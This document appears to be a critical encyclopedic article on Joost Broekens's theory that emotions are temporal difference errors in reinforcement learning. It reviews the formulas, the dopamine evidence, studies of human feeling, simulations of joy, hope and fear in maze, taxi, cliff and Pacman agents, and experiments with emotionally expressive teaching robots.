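# Joost Broekens's temporal difference reinforcement learning theory of emotion

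## The claim that emotions are learning signals

Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Leiden University who works on simulated emotion in robots and virtual characters, proposed the temporal difference reinforcement learning (TDRL) theory of emotion. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) holds that all emotions are manifestations of one signal, the assessment of how much better or worse a situation has just become than was expected. The signal comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent (an animal, a robot or a simulated character) can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers in that field call it the temporal difference error, or TD error. In TDRL theory, a positive error is joy and a negative error is distress, while hope and fear are errors that arise when the agent imagines what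 may happen.

Broekens explains the idea with two scenes from his own family. In one, his six-year-old son is having fun climbing on rocks. In the other, the boy looks down into a deep ravine while his mother holds him, and she is afraid. The climbing is objectively more dangerous, yet the boy feels no fear in either scene. Broekens attributes this to the boy not looking ahead, so nothing he thinks of makes his situation worse. His mother knows that children do random things, so she imagines him falling and her own situation becoming drastically worse. She feels this worsening although she knows it has not happened. Fear therefore requires the capacity to feel distress and to look ahead, and it occurs when looking ahead triggers distress.

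Broekens adds that imagining the fall changes how she values her options, which makes her afraid. The same change, rather than the fear, makes her hold the boy firmly.

### Reinforcement learning and the TD error

At any moment a reinforcement-learning agent is in some state s, its situation as it perceives it, and chooses an action a. It then finds itself in a new state s′ and receives a reward r, a number that can be negative. Rewards often come late, so the agent has to work out which earlier actions led to them. A frog that falls ill fifteen minutes after eating a green insect, for example, would have to connect the illness with the insect. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and agents solve it by learning values. The value Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as it usually does, with later rewards discounted.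 The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, favours actions of high value but sometimes tries others.

For his exposition Broekens uses a simple method called SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. At each step the agent corrects the value of the action it has just taken:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent selects in the new state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes future reward count for less than present reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in the brackets is the TD error:

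r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The first two terms together are what the action now appears to be worth, given the reward just received and the prospects in the new state. The last term is the agent's previous estimate. Suppose the agent expected 5 from an action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where its next action is worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 9 − 5 = 5, and with α at 0.1, the agent raises its estimate from 5 to 5.5. If this keeps happening, the estimate approaches 10 and the error approaches 0, even though the agent still receives a reward of 1 each time. Broekens ties emotion to this error rather than to the reward.

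SARSA is a model-free method, meaning the agent learns values from experience alone. A model-based agent also learns P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and can use it to simulate events that have not happened. In these terms, the mother at the ravine is using a model of the world.

### Development of the theory

Broekens credits initial ideas to Brown and Wagner (1964) and to David Redish, who modelled addiction as reward learning gone wrong. He also extends the work of the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who holds that emotions give feedback on behaviour, and of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who derives emotions from reward and punishment. The project began with a master's thesis that Broekens supervised at Delft, *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions* (Jacobs, 2013), which looked for counterparts of emotions among the quantities a learning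 agent computes. *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker, 2014) and *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker, 2015) presented the first published models. *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2016) then modelled hope and fear anew, basing them on imagined futures. The full theory appeared as a preprint in July 2018. *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret* (Broekens and Dai, 2019) added regret, and *Simulating Fear as Anticipation of Temporal Differences* (Dai and Broekens, 2021) reported an experiment on simulated fear. Most recently, *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) turned the size of the TD error into a signal meant to show a robot's human teacher that the robot is learning.

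### What counts as an emotion

Jacobs's thesis took its list of emotions from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions arise from evaluating what an event means for one's goals and concerns. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes these evaluations as few and general. Primary appraisals concern how an event affects a goal, and secondary appraisals concern whether one can cope with it. A cancelled flight matters to someone who wants to get home, but it matters less if there is a night train. Someone who hoped to stay another day may be delighted. Appraisal theorists study which evaluations correspond to which emotions, and Broekens proposes a computation that may underlie this process.

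Broekens's own definition of emotion has five elements. An emotion is a reaction to an event, which can be any change in the organism's state, including a thought. For example, a person who has just imagined winning the lottery is in a different state from a moment earlier. An emotion also has a positive or negative valence. It is based on bodily sensations and needs but is not identical to them. It gives feedback on what has just happened, on what may happen, or, in disappointment and relief, on an earlier hope or fear. Finally, it goes with a change in future action, though no emotion dictates one particular behaviour.

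Many states do not meet these conditions. Moods last too long and do not react to a particular event. Broekens classes surprise, confusion and flow (complete absorption in a task) as states of information processing, since news can be surprising without being good or bad. Pain, hunger and disgust at a foul taste are fixed signals with a built-in meaning, and the theory treats them as sources of reward and punishment. He calls rage, sexual drive and startle proto-emotions, which are hard-wired responses that involve no evaluation of how an event has changed things. Anger at someone who has done harm does count as an emotion, even though rage does not. He leaves out reactions to music and humour for now.

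So "all emotions" is a narrower claim than it sounds. After the exclusions, it covers only valenced reactions to change that give feedback and alter future action, which is close to an everyday description of the TD error. To that extent, the claim partly follows from how emotion is defined. Neutral surprise is the clearest example. The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein counts surprise among the seven emotions of his belief-desire theory, which derives emotions from how strongly a person believes and desires a state of affairs. A surprise that is neither good nor bad comes with a TD error of zero, so if it is an emotion, the claim about all emotions is false. Broekens replies that its status is "a definitional issue rather than a fundamental issue".

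Scientists can reasonably redraw a category, as zoologists did when they stopped classing whales as fish, provided that the new category is useful. The theory's narrower category of emotion would be useful because it supports a prediction that the definition does not guarantee. Among the states that still count as emotions, valence and strength should follow the sign and size of the adjustment in value, not the reward or the level of value already reached. Joy that stayed undiminished through a long run of perfectly expected rewards would count against the theory.

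### The argument from three parallels

Broekens's case rests on likenesses between emotion and TD error in what elicits them, what they do to behaviour and what they are for.

The most detailed parallel is in how emotions are elicited. Most theorists agree that an emotion arises when a person's situation changes in a way that matters to that person. A TD error likewise requires a transition between states, and it differs from zero only if the transition alters the reward the agent can expect. Emotions and TD errors both have a direction and a strength. Broekens also cites the common finding that arousal tends to rise with the strength of a feeling, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Similarly, a large TD error in either direction marks an event that deserves attention and may call for different behaviour.

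Emotions change what people are inclined to do, and TD errors change the action values from which a policy selects. In the simplest rule Broekens gives, the probability of an action is its value divided by the summed values of all available actions, so correcting one value changes the probability of every action. But the ravine example is a problem for this parallel. If the mother's grip comes from the adjustment in value, and her fear only manifests that adjustment, then her fear has no separate influence on what she does. Strictly speaking, the premise that emotions influence action would then hold only if fear and the adjustment were the same thing, which is the conclusion the argument is supposed to reach. The ample evidence that emotions accompany changes in behaviour is equally consistent with the adjustment causing fear, or with another process causing both.

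The parallel in purpose supports the claim least. Emotions help an animal survive and do well, and the TD error helps an agent gather reward over the long run (or enough of it, since Broekens thinks animals settle for "good enough"). But hunger, pain and startle also help an animal survive, and he does not count them as emotions.

### Manifestation or correlation

How much these likenesses show depends on what Broekens means by "manifestation", and his wording varies. He writes that the adjustments the mother feels when she is afraid "are actual temporal difference errors", which is a statement of identity. But he also writes that the update "manifests itself as joy", which could mean that the update causes joy. He denies that machines that learn this way feel anything, so on his view the error is not enough for an emotion unless it occurs in a living body with needs.

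Broekens had raised the problem himself in 2017, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*. He notes that dopamine signalling in the brain correlates with both the TD error and euphoria, that people laugh less at a joke they keep hearing, just as the error fades with repetition, and that expectation affects both joy and the error. He then asks whether joy therefore equals the TD error, and answers only that researchers need testable hypotheses. His caution is sound, because two things that each correlate with dopamine need not correlate with each other. More than one signal may also fit the same label. For an agent's sense of control, Broekens finds two equally plausible candidates: the difference in value between the present situation and the next, and the spread between the best and worst values available in the next.

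Simulations that compare a signal's behavior with an emotion's can rule out a candidate signal, but they are poor at singling one out. Jacobs and colleagues, for example, identified hope and fear with the value of the agent's current state. In their simulations, this signal appeared after joy and distress, as fear does in infants, and simulated fear faded over time, as conditioned fear does in animals. They could not confirm that lower expectations reduce hope, but they concluded that the model was plausible. Two years later, Moerland and colleagues stopped identifying hope and fear with this value, because a state's value averages over good and bad futures, whereas people hope for or dread particular events. The signal they dropped had passed two of the tests meant to justify calling it hope and fear, the order of development and the fading of fear.

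Parallels can still support an identity. Physicists accepted that heat is molecular motion because the identification explained so much, and in exact quantities. Broekens sets a similar standard for giving a learning signal an emotional label. The label must make theoretical sense, simulations must reproduce general features of the emotion, and the signal must match measured intensities of emotion. In 2018 he claimed progress on the first two and left the third to future work. He restated the full claim in a 2024 talk, *What Reinforcement Learning can tell us about Emotions*. Hilpert and colleagues are more guarded and "do not claim equivalence between the TD error and affect", though their signal is a teaching aid and does not need that equivalence to work.

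### The evidence from dopamine

Broekens also takes an overlap in brain regions as a sign that emotion and reward learning are related. Studies of both implicate the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the basal ganglia. Because each of these regions has many functions, the overlap is weak evidence for any stronger claim, such as that emotions are learning signals.

He also cites work on dopamine neurons, which is more specific. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount how Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that many of these neurons in macaques fire much as the TD error formula predicts. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded cells fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. A fully expected reward did not change their firing. Later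 experiments on rats added causal evidence. An animal that has learned that one cue predicts a reward normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because the reward is already expected. When researchers used light to stimulate the dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

Other laboratories have replicated the core finding across tasks, species and recording methods, but exceptions have accumulated. Dopamine neurons with different targets in the brain behave differently, and many show nothing like a TD error. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release climbed steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected, although the standard formula gives no error in that case. A modest change to the formula can account for that result. Dopamine's role in learning without any reward is harder to account for, and *Striatal dopamine signals errors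 in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2025) provides recent evidence of it. *The phantastic organ* sets out a rival account, in which dopamine tracks confidence in one's current plan. An unexpected reward raises that confidence, so the two accounts often predict the same recordings. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the TD framework significantly or to abandon it.

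TDRL theory could still be true if dopamine did not carry the error signal, because the theory requires only that the brain compute an error in value somewhere. Broekens would have more difficulty if dopamine carried errors of every kind, including errors about facts that are neither good nor bad. Dopamine activity would then often signal what he calls neutral surprise, and it could no longer serve as a marker for emotion in his sense. Even the recordings that best fit the formula measure only firing and learning, and do not show what, if anything, the monkeys felt.

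## Joy and distress as prediction errors

If joy is a positive TD error and distress a negative one, then how an event feels depends on what the person expected beforehand. Broekens rejects two simpler accounts, that joy follows the reward itself and that it follows the value of the person's new situation, mainly because joy can fade while reward and value stay high.

### Why joy is neither reward nor value

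Suppose two people each own half a million. One has just won it, while the other owned a million yesterday and has lost half. They have the same wealth, and so roughly the same prospects, but the first is delighted and the second is distressed. The TD error differs in the same way, being positive for the winner and negative for the loser.

Broekens complicates the example by allowing that the loser might compare what is left with having no money, and be glad. People do console themselves this way, but the formula fixes the point of comparison at the value the person expected a moment ago. If people can pick another one, the theory becomes compatible with almost any feeling about the loss. A test therefore has to measure expectations separately from feelings.

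His other argument against identifying joy with reward is that rewards come in different kinds, such as sugary food or a gentle touch, whereas nobody feels "money joy" as something different from "holiday joy". This is a reason not to identify joy with any particular bodily pleasure, but it does not rule out the reward in the formula, because that reward is already a single number covering pleasures and pains of every kind.

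Broekens argues against equating joy with value by citing a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, who, as he reports it, found no measurable difference in joy a year after a lottery win. The winner's prospects are still better than before, so joy cannot simply reflect them. A learning agent in a world full of rewards would also come to assign a high value to every state, and Broekens thinks such a world would feel very comfortable but bring less and less joy. He tentatively suggests that value may correspond to mood. The lottery finding only weakly supports the TD error account, since any theory in which people get used to good fortune predicts it.

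The TD error gives a more exact account of habituation, the process of getting used to things. Broekens gives the example of someone who keeps giving flowers and getting a pleasing reaction, until one day the reaction does not come. Suppose the reaction is worth 10 and no further rewards follow. The giver expects nothing at first and has a learning rate of 0.5, so each experience moves the expectation halfway towards what happened.

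| Occasion | Expected value | Reward | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 9.375 | 0 | −9.375 |

Joy halves each time, and the missing reaction on the fifth occasion then causes distress almost as strong as the first joy. If joy were the reward itself, it would stay at 10 for four occasions and drop to a neutral 0 on the fifth. If joy were the expected value, it would grow with repetition. The theory doesn't specify how fast joy declines, though, because the learning rate is a free parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first four errors would be 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, so a slow decline would fit the theory as well as a fast one.

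Broekens also uses habituation to explain why children have stronger and more frequent emotions than adults. He proposes that adults have largely finished learning. They live by habit and anticipate most changes, so they rarely make large prediction errors. The usual explanation is instead that a child's prefrontal cortex cannot yet hold emotions back.

### The maze simulations

The first published formula for joy was not quite the TD error. Jacobs and colleagues defined the joy an agent feels on moving from state s to state s′ as

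(r + V(s′) − V(s))(1 − P)

where P is the probability of that transition, according to the agent's model of the world. A negative result is distress. The factor 1 − P makes joy stronger when the transition was unlikely, in line with appraisal theories that treat unexpectedness as a separate influence on intensity.

But the error in brackets already reflects unexpectedness, so the formula includes it twice. Suppose an agent has learned that a reward of 10 comes nine times in ten. It values its state at 9, so the reward produces an error of 1. If the reward came only one time in ten, the error would be 9. The unexpectedness factor multiplies the first error by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, so the rarer reward produces 81 times as much joy instead of 9 times.

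The formula also leaves out the discount factor γ. The agent still discounts when it learns values, so if γ is 0.9, a state one step before a state worth 10 is worth 9. Taking that step counts as a gain of 1, even if the agent has taken it a thousand times. The TD error discounts the new state's value to 9, which removes the gain.

Later versions of the theory restore γ and drop the factor 1 − P. In *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, Broekens and Chetouani (2021) define joy as a positive TD error and distress as a negative one. They illustrate habituation with an agent that learns its way through a maze of 10 by 10 squares to a reward of 5. Its TD errors become smaller and rarer as it learns.

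The fullest account of the early simulations is in Jacobs's thesis. He put an agent in a maze on a 5-by-5 grid, with one reward worth 1. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. After collecting the reward, the agent went back to the start. Jacobs ran 50 such agents for 10,000 steps each, with all values starting at 0.

Joy appeared before hope in Jacobs's agents. He compared this order with infant development, in which joy appears by about three months and fear at seven or eight. But he equated hope with the value of the current state, and every value stayed at 0 until the agent had found a reward, which produced joy. As he acknowledges, he constructed the mapping so that hope could not come first. The match with infants therefore follows from the definitions and adds little evidence that they are right.

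Joy also habituated, but at first for the wrong reason. It spiked when an agent first collected the reward, then stayed at zero for a long time. The final move had always succeeded, so the agent treated success as certain, and the factor 1 − P was zero. Joy returned, much weaker, once a move had failed. Jacobs notes that people habituate more slowly and suggests giving the agent some initial knowledge of the world. The later versions drop the factor, which also removes the problem.

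Even after long experience, joy did not quite fall to zero. Jacobs attributed this to discounting and thought it realistic, since people still enjoy a reward they have often received. Under the later formula, a fully expected reward brings no joy. Broekens would have to count the remaining enjoyment as pleasure in the reward, which he distinguishes from emotion.

Jacobs tested the effect of randomness in two ways. When he raised the chance of a failed move from 10 to 25 per cent, joy and distress became more intense. But for a successful move, this change by itself raises the factor 1 − P from 0.1 to 0.25, so the formula largely guarantees the result. In the other test, he moved the reward to a random square each time an agent collected it, so the chance of finding it on a given square was only about 6 per cent. Joy became much stronger and did not wear off. This result does not depend on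 the factor 1 − P, because an agent that cannot learn where the reward will be keeps making large TD errors.

Jacobs found no support for psychologists' view that people with lower expectations get more joy from the same outcome. To lower his agents' expectations, he added a small penalty for bumping into walls. Hope barely changed, and joy fell slightly instead of rising, because the agents valued each state by the best action available there and so ignored penalties they could avoid. The penalty also steered them away from useless moves, so they learned the maze faster and ended up with slightly higher expectations than without it.

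The test therefore did not create the condition it was meant to study, so it neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. Jacobs did lower expectations another way, by cutting γ from 0.9 to 0.5, and joy then became more intense. But his formula for joy omits γ, so heavier discounting makes each step towards the reward look like a larger gain, whether or not the agent expected it.

In their 2015 journal article, Broekens and colleagues again reported that simulated joy and distress reproduce the dynamics of the real emotions. This claim is fair for habituation, but most of the other successes result partly from how the authors defined the signals.

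### Measurements of human feeling

A stronger test is to ask people how they feel when results differ from what they expected. Rutledge, Skandali, Dayan and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose between safe and risky sums of money. Every few choices, the researchers asked them how happy they were at that moment. Recent expectations and prediction errors together explained their answers, but total earnings did not. The same pattern held among 18,420 people who played a smartphone version of the task.

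TDRL theory can accommodate the influence of expectations. An attractive gamble improves a person's prospects as soon as it is offered, so it produces a positive prediction error before anyone knows the result. The theory fits less well with the finding that reported happiness reflected several past events, because it ties joy to a single event. People who say how happy they are may be describing something closer to a mood.

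In *Temporal dynamics of real-world emotion are more strongly linked to prediction error than outcome*, Villano, Otto, Ezie and colleagues (2020) studied exam grades, a result that mattered more to the participants. University students predicted their grades and reported their emotions after learning the real ones. The gap between the actual and the predicted grade explained the students' emotions better than the grade itself.

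An experiment by Blain and Rutledge (2020) is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, participants learned which option was more likely to win, while the size of the prize varied independently. Their happiness followed errors about the probability of winning, which they needed for learning. It did not follow the reward prediction error, which also depends on the size of the prize. Under the TD formula, a win of 80 should bring four times as much joy as an equally unexpected win of 20.

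Broekens could reply that errors about probability mattered because the participants were learning about probabilities. But he defines joy as a change in expected reward, and a larger prize changes expected reward more. These studies suggest that prediction errors explain feelings better than outcomes do, but they do not establish that the relevant error is the one in his formula.

Broekens doubts that adults are suitable experimental subjects. They cannot stop imagining things during an experiment, and what they imagine may produce emotions. They are practised at calming themselves. Decades of associations affect how they react to any stimulus, and the words they have for emotions probably shape what they report. They have also formed so many habits that their prediction errors are small, especially in a laboratory where they sit at a desk and push buttons, much as they do at work. He concludes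 that researchers need reliable ways to measure the intensity of emotion in children and animals.

These are reasonable worries, but they make the theory harder to refute. Its defenders can cite adults' reports as support when they agree with the TD error and blame the subjects when they do not. Animals and infants cannot say how they feel, so researchers would have to infer their emotions from behaviour. But the theory holds that TD errors also change behaviour, so a change in behaviour might reveal only the error, and the comparison would be circular. Researchers would need a sign of emotion validated independently of learning.

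The worries also apply less to some results than to others. Random noise in adults' reports would tend to hide a link between prediction error and feeling, so it does not explain why Rutledge and colleagues found one. It also does not readily explain why, in the later experiment, the same people's happiness followed one kind of error and not the other.

### Emotional signals for robot teachers

The theory has a practical use even if robots feel nothing. People who teach a robot often cannot tell whether it is learning by exploring or is lost. Broekens and Chetouani propose that the robot should show them by expressing its TD errors as emotions.

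They imagine a new household robot wandering around a bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room, but it returns to the bedroom. If the robot looked joyful while exploring and distressed when led away, the owner would understand that it was learning something there. The robot could in turn treat the owner's anger as a negative TD error, and encouragement as a sign that its present plan will turn out well.

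The robot in this story looks joyful only because its designers made reducing uncertainty rewarding. If it were rewarded only for fetching drinks, it might wander around the bedroom with no prediction error to express.

Broekens and Chetouani leave several problems unsolved. The theory treats a run of negative errors as distress, but a teacher might understand it better as frustration. An error lasts a single step, which is too short for a natural expression to appear and fade. If a robot looks afraid, people will probably expect it to do something about the danger.

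In a master's thesis at Delft that Broekens supervised, Lycklama à Nijeholt (2023) tested the idea with 61 people. Each taught NAO, a small humanoid robot, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on command. For 20 participants, the robot showed no emotion. For another 20, it expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases such as "Hooray" whenever an actual or anticipated TD error was large enough. For the remaining 21, it also named the colour that the hope or fear was about.

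The robot's emotions did not significantly affect how quickly it learned or how people taught it. Participants rated the robot with emotions as more novel than the neutral one (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). None of the other ratings differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

Lycklama à Nijeholt attributes the result largely to the task, which was so simple that teachers could see for themselves which colours the robot knew. Teachers also had little use for the extra information, because the robot's rewards were fixed in advance and they could influence its learning only by choosing the order of the colours. They had to teach it red even if it was afraid of red. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about harder tasks, in which a teacher could step in to help. It does show that people can recognise a robot's emotion without understanding its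 cause. Participants who saw the emotions could identify all of them, but one thought that the robot feared colours with negative associations, because the colour it happened to fear was red.

Lycklama à Nijeholt also describes two earlier robot studies. One was inconclusive about whether emotional expressions made learning easier to follow, and the other found a slight improvement.

Hilpert and colleagues took a different approach. They began with a particular misunderstanding, which they found in a collection of 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents. Observers often concluded that an agent was learning nothing when it was in fact exploring or making slow progress. The researchers' signal, called Insight, is meant to correct this. It is the average size of the last N TD errors:

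Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

Here δ₁ to δ_N are the errors, and the vertical bars remove their signs, so a pleasant surprise counts the same as an equally large disappointment. The researchers ignored the signs because a teacher needs to know how much the agent is learning, and the agent can learn as much from failure as from success. Without signs, Insight has no valence, so it is neither joy nor distress and does not meet Broekens's definition of an emotion.

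The researchers tested Insight on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8-by-8 grid, with N set to 5. The robot earned 0.5 for each patch of dirt it cleaned and 1 for reaching the exit, and it lost 1 for breaking a vase. They ran the simulation for 300 episodes with each of five random seeds.

Early on, Insight spiked whenever the robot received a reward or a penalty. The highest peaks came in roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot was visibly collecting more reward. Weakening waves of Insight continued after the robot's behaviour had settled. During this period, the peak moved from the exit back towards the start, as the robot passed the value of the exit back to earlier squares. A teacher who could see the signal would know that the robot was still learning.

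By the end, Insight had faded almost everywhere except near the vases. The robot had learned to avoid them, so it broke them too rarely for the error to wear off. The researchers liken this lasting Insight to trauma, though they say the word should not be taken literally.

A high Insight reading does not always mean the agent is making progress. If a reward of 10 came at random half the time, the agent would settle on a value of about 5 and then be wrong by about 5 each time. Insight would stay high even though the agent had nothing left to learn. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested whether teachers understand the signal or teach better with it.

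## Hope, fear and regret from imagined outcomes

Hope and fear, unlike joy and distress, concern events that may never happen. Broekens and his collaborators first modelled them as the value of the agent's current state, and later as TD errors that arise when the agent simulates possible futures.

### Hope and fear as the value of a state

Jacobs and colleagues treated a positive state value V(s) as hope and a negative one as fear, and Broekens and colleagues kept this definition in 2015.

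The definition gives a simple account of fear extinction, the fading of a learned fear when the feared event stops happening. On one explanation, called new learning, an animal remembers the danger but learns that other things can follow the same signal. Suppose a corridor led to a punishment of −1 on an agent's first two visits and to nothing on the next eight. An agent that estimates probabilities by counting now puts the chance of punishment at 20 per cent, so the value of the corridor has risen from −1 to −0.2. The two punishments remain in its counts but have less weight. Jacobs describes another route, in which the agent learns to avoid the punished action and its fear fades because it controls the outcome. Neither route readily explains why extinguished fears often return when an animal meets the old signal in a new place.

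If a coin toss will bring either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, the average value of waiting for it is 0, which would mean neither hope nor fear, though a person might well feel both. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014) therefore splits value into a part from good pathways, called hope, and a part from bad ones, called fear. Broekens and Baarslag simulated 5,000 learners in each of 12 conditions, and the only ones to become persistent gamblers were those that valued an option by its best possible outcome. Optimistic learners generally had less fear, but in the gambling task the persistent gamblers' fear grew over time.

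Broekens later gave another reason for abandoning value, because it does not fade with familiarity. An agent that knew its world completely would always be hopeful if that world was rich and always afraid if it was harsh. Broekens holds that people do not hope for or fear things they know completely and are used to. Splitting value into good and bad pathways does not solve this problem, since a good pathway keeps its value however familiar it becomes.

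### Hope and fear as anticipated TD errors

In Moerland and colleagues' model, the agent learns how its world responds by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state and by averaging the rewards. After every real step, it updates the value of the action it took, then works backwards through the states that lead there, starting with those most affected by the change. Without these backward updates, the values of earlier states would be out of date, and the agent would find errors in its imagined futures merely because it had not finished updating.

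Before it acts, the agent simulates a number of futures from its current state, up to a fixed number of steps. It cannot examine every possible sequence, so it uses a form of tree search that favours promising actions but gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. For each future state s′ that it reaches, it calculates how much better or worse off it would be than it now expects. For a path of d steps from the current state s₀, this is

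D = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_(d−1) + γᵈV(s′) − V(s₀)

This is the TD error extended over several steps. The agent also calculates the probability P of the path, by multiplying the chance that it will choose each action by the chance that the world will respond as imagined. Hope and fear are then

Hope(s₀) = the highest P × D over all future states s′, if positive

Fear(s₀) = the lowest P × D over all future states s′, if negative

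If several paths lead to the same state, the agent adds up their products. The formula follows Reisenzein's belief-desire theory, with probability as the strength of belief and the TD error as the strength of desire. The agent can also report what it hopes for or fears, which is the future state with the highest or lowest product. In these experiments the search did not affect the agent's choices, so hope and fear did not influence its behaviour.

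Jacobs had written down one-step versions of these formulas in 2013 and rejected them. He objected that an agent would be afraid wherever a loss was possible, even in a world where almost every action brought a reward. The objection still applies to the later model, although the fear is weak if the agent is unlikely to make the wrong move.

Multiplying probability by loss also lets a likely small loss outweigh an unlikely large one. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1 gives −0.01, while a 90 per cent chance of losing 0.02 gives −0.018, so the agent fears the smaller loss. Moerland and colleagues had this problem in early trials with a cliff. At some distance from the edge, their agent feared "making a step back" more than falling, although its search had found the cliff. They concluded that they should have made falling much worse relative to taking a step. In the published experiment a fall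 is 1,000 times as bad as a step, a ratio they still call debatable.

Raising the penalty until the agent fears the cliff would mean choosing the reward to produce the desired result. The problem may be the multiplication by probability itself, since many people fear an unlikely plane crash more than a likely delay.

For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the formula makes hope and fear equally strong whatever the odds, if the agent knows them, because the positive and negative errors cancel out on average. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 and otherwise wins nothing. An agent that knows the odds values the ticket at 1, so its hope is 0.01 × (100 − 1) = 0.99 and its fear is 0.99 × (0 − 1) = −0.99. Broekens uses a lottery ticket as an example of hope, but under this formula its buyer would be just as afraid of losing.

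### The taxi, the cliff and Pacman

Moerland and colleagues tested the model in three small simulated worlds. In the first, a taxi picked up a passenger at one fixed place and delivered them to another. The agent received a reward of 1 for a successful delivery, but 30 per cent of drop-offs failed and brought a penalty of 0.1. Every other move brought a penalty of 0.01. At each step the agent simulated 300 futures of up to seven moves.

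The taxi first delivered its passenger after about 400 steps, but it showed no hope on its next approaches. No proper drop-off had failed yet, so it treated the world as deterministic and success as certain, and the reward was already part of what it expected. At around step 500 a drop-off failed, and from then on hope appeared whenever the taxi neared its destination.

Hope can reasonably be said to require uncertainty, as it does in Reisenzein's theory. But the taxi treated success as certain only because it estimated probabilities by counting, so one success in one attempt gave a probability of 100 per cent. Few people would be so sure after a single success. Moerland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs a better way to represent the uncertainty in its estimates. Requiring uncertainty is less convincing for fear, because it rules out fear of harm that is certain. A patient can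 dread tomorrow's painful operation without doubting that it will happen.

After the taxi had learned its world, its hope was higher when it made 5 per cent of its moves at random than when it made 20 per cent at random, because fewer random moves made it more likely to follow the route to the goal. Its hope was zero in two corners because they were eight moves from a completed delivery and it could look only seven moves ahead.

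The cliff world tested fear. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off the cliff and −0.001 for any other move. The squares beside the cliff were slippery, with a 1 per cent chance of sliding in each direction, so the best route stayed a row away from them. An agent that simulated 100 futures of four steps detected the cliff from up to four squares away. Agents that looked only two steps ahead, or simulated only 15 futures, sometimes missed it from three or four squares away.

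Fear also depended on how the agent expected to behave. Some agents used an ε-greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action except on a small share of moves, when it picks at random. Their fear rose steeply beside the cliff, because a random move could take them over the edge. Others used a softmax policy, which makes lower-valued actions less likely. These agents practically ruled out stepping off the cliff but might still stray onto the slippery squares, so they were more afraid at a distance.

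Broekens reads these results as replicating psychological findings that fear weakens with a sense of control, grows with rumination and grows as a threat comes closer. The effect of closeness is clear, though it largely follows from multiplying probabilities along a path. The comparison with rumination is weaker. More simulation increased fear because it helped the agent find the cliff, whereas people who ruminate usually know what they are afraid of and keep returning to it. In the comparison with control, the two policies changed where fear was strongest as well as how strong it was.

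In the third world, Pacman received a reward of 1 for reaching a pellet in the centre of a maze and −1 if a ghost caught it. The ghost moved towards Pacman 80 per cent of the time and otherwise at random. Pacman could see whether the ghost was in a corridor, but not how far away it was. The researchers let Pacman learn for 100,000 steps, then mapped its hope and fear.

When a ghost was somewhere below, an ε-greedy Pacman was most afraid near the bottom of the corridor, where the ghost had to be close. A softmax Pacman was less afraid there, because it was almost certain to flee up. Higher up, going down could be worthwhile, so it was less certain to flee and relatively more afraid. With no ghost in sight, Pacman feared capture almost everywhere, especially just before corners.

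The hope signal also peaked before corners, where the agent might turn and find the way still clear. The signal was weak next to the pellet because the agent almost fully expected to get there. Moerland and colleagues had not expected this result but took it to suggest that the signals were plausible. The result would be more useful as a prediction, since many people might instead report that their hope grows as they get closer to a prize.

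### How people judge simulated fear

In these experiments, the researchers who built the model also judged whether its emotions were plausible. For a University of Twente thesis, *Human perception of an adaptive agent's fear*, Dai (2019) asked 237 people to evaluate fear calculated in different ways. The results favoured a calculation that looked far ahead and assumed the agent would make 10 per cent of its moves at random. Dai concluded that people could understand the simulated fear if the agent expressed it properly.

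Dai's result is a little surprising, because Moerland and colleagues had thought it unreasonable for an agent to fear walking off a cliff at random and expected softmax to give more realistic signals. The result supports using the calculation in robots that people need to understand, but it is weak evidence about human fear. People can agree that an agent in danger ought to look afraid even if their own fear is not an anticipated TD error.

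### Disappointment and relief

Anticipation also affects how people feel when the outcome arrives. Broekens describes disappointment as a negative correction to anticipated joy, and relief as a positive correction to anticipated distress. His example is a lottery ticket with every number right except the last.

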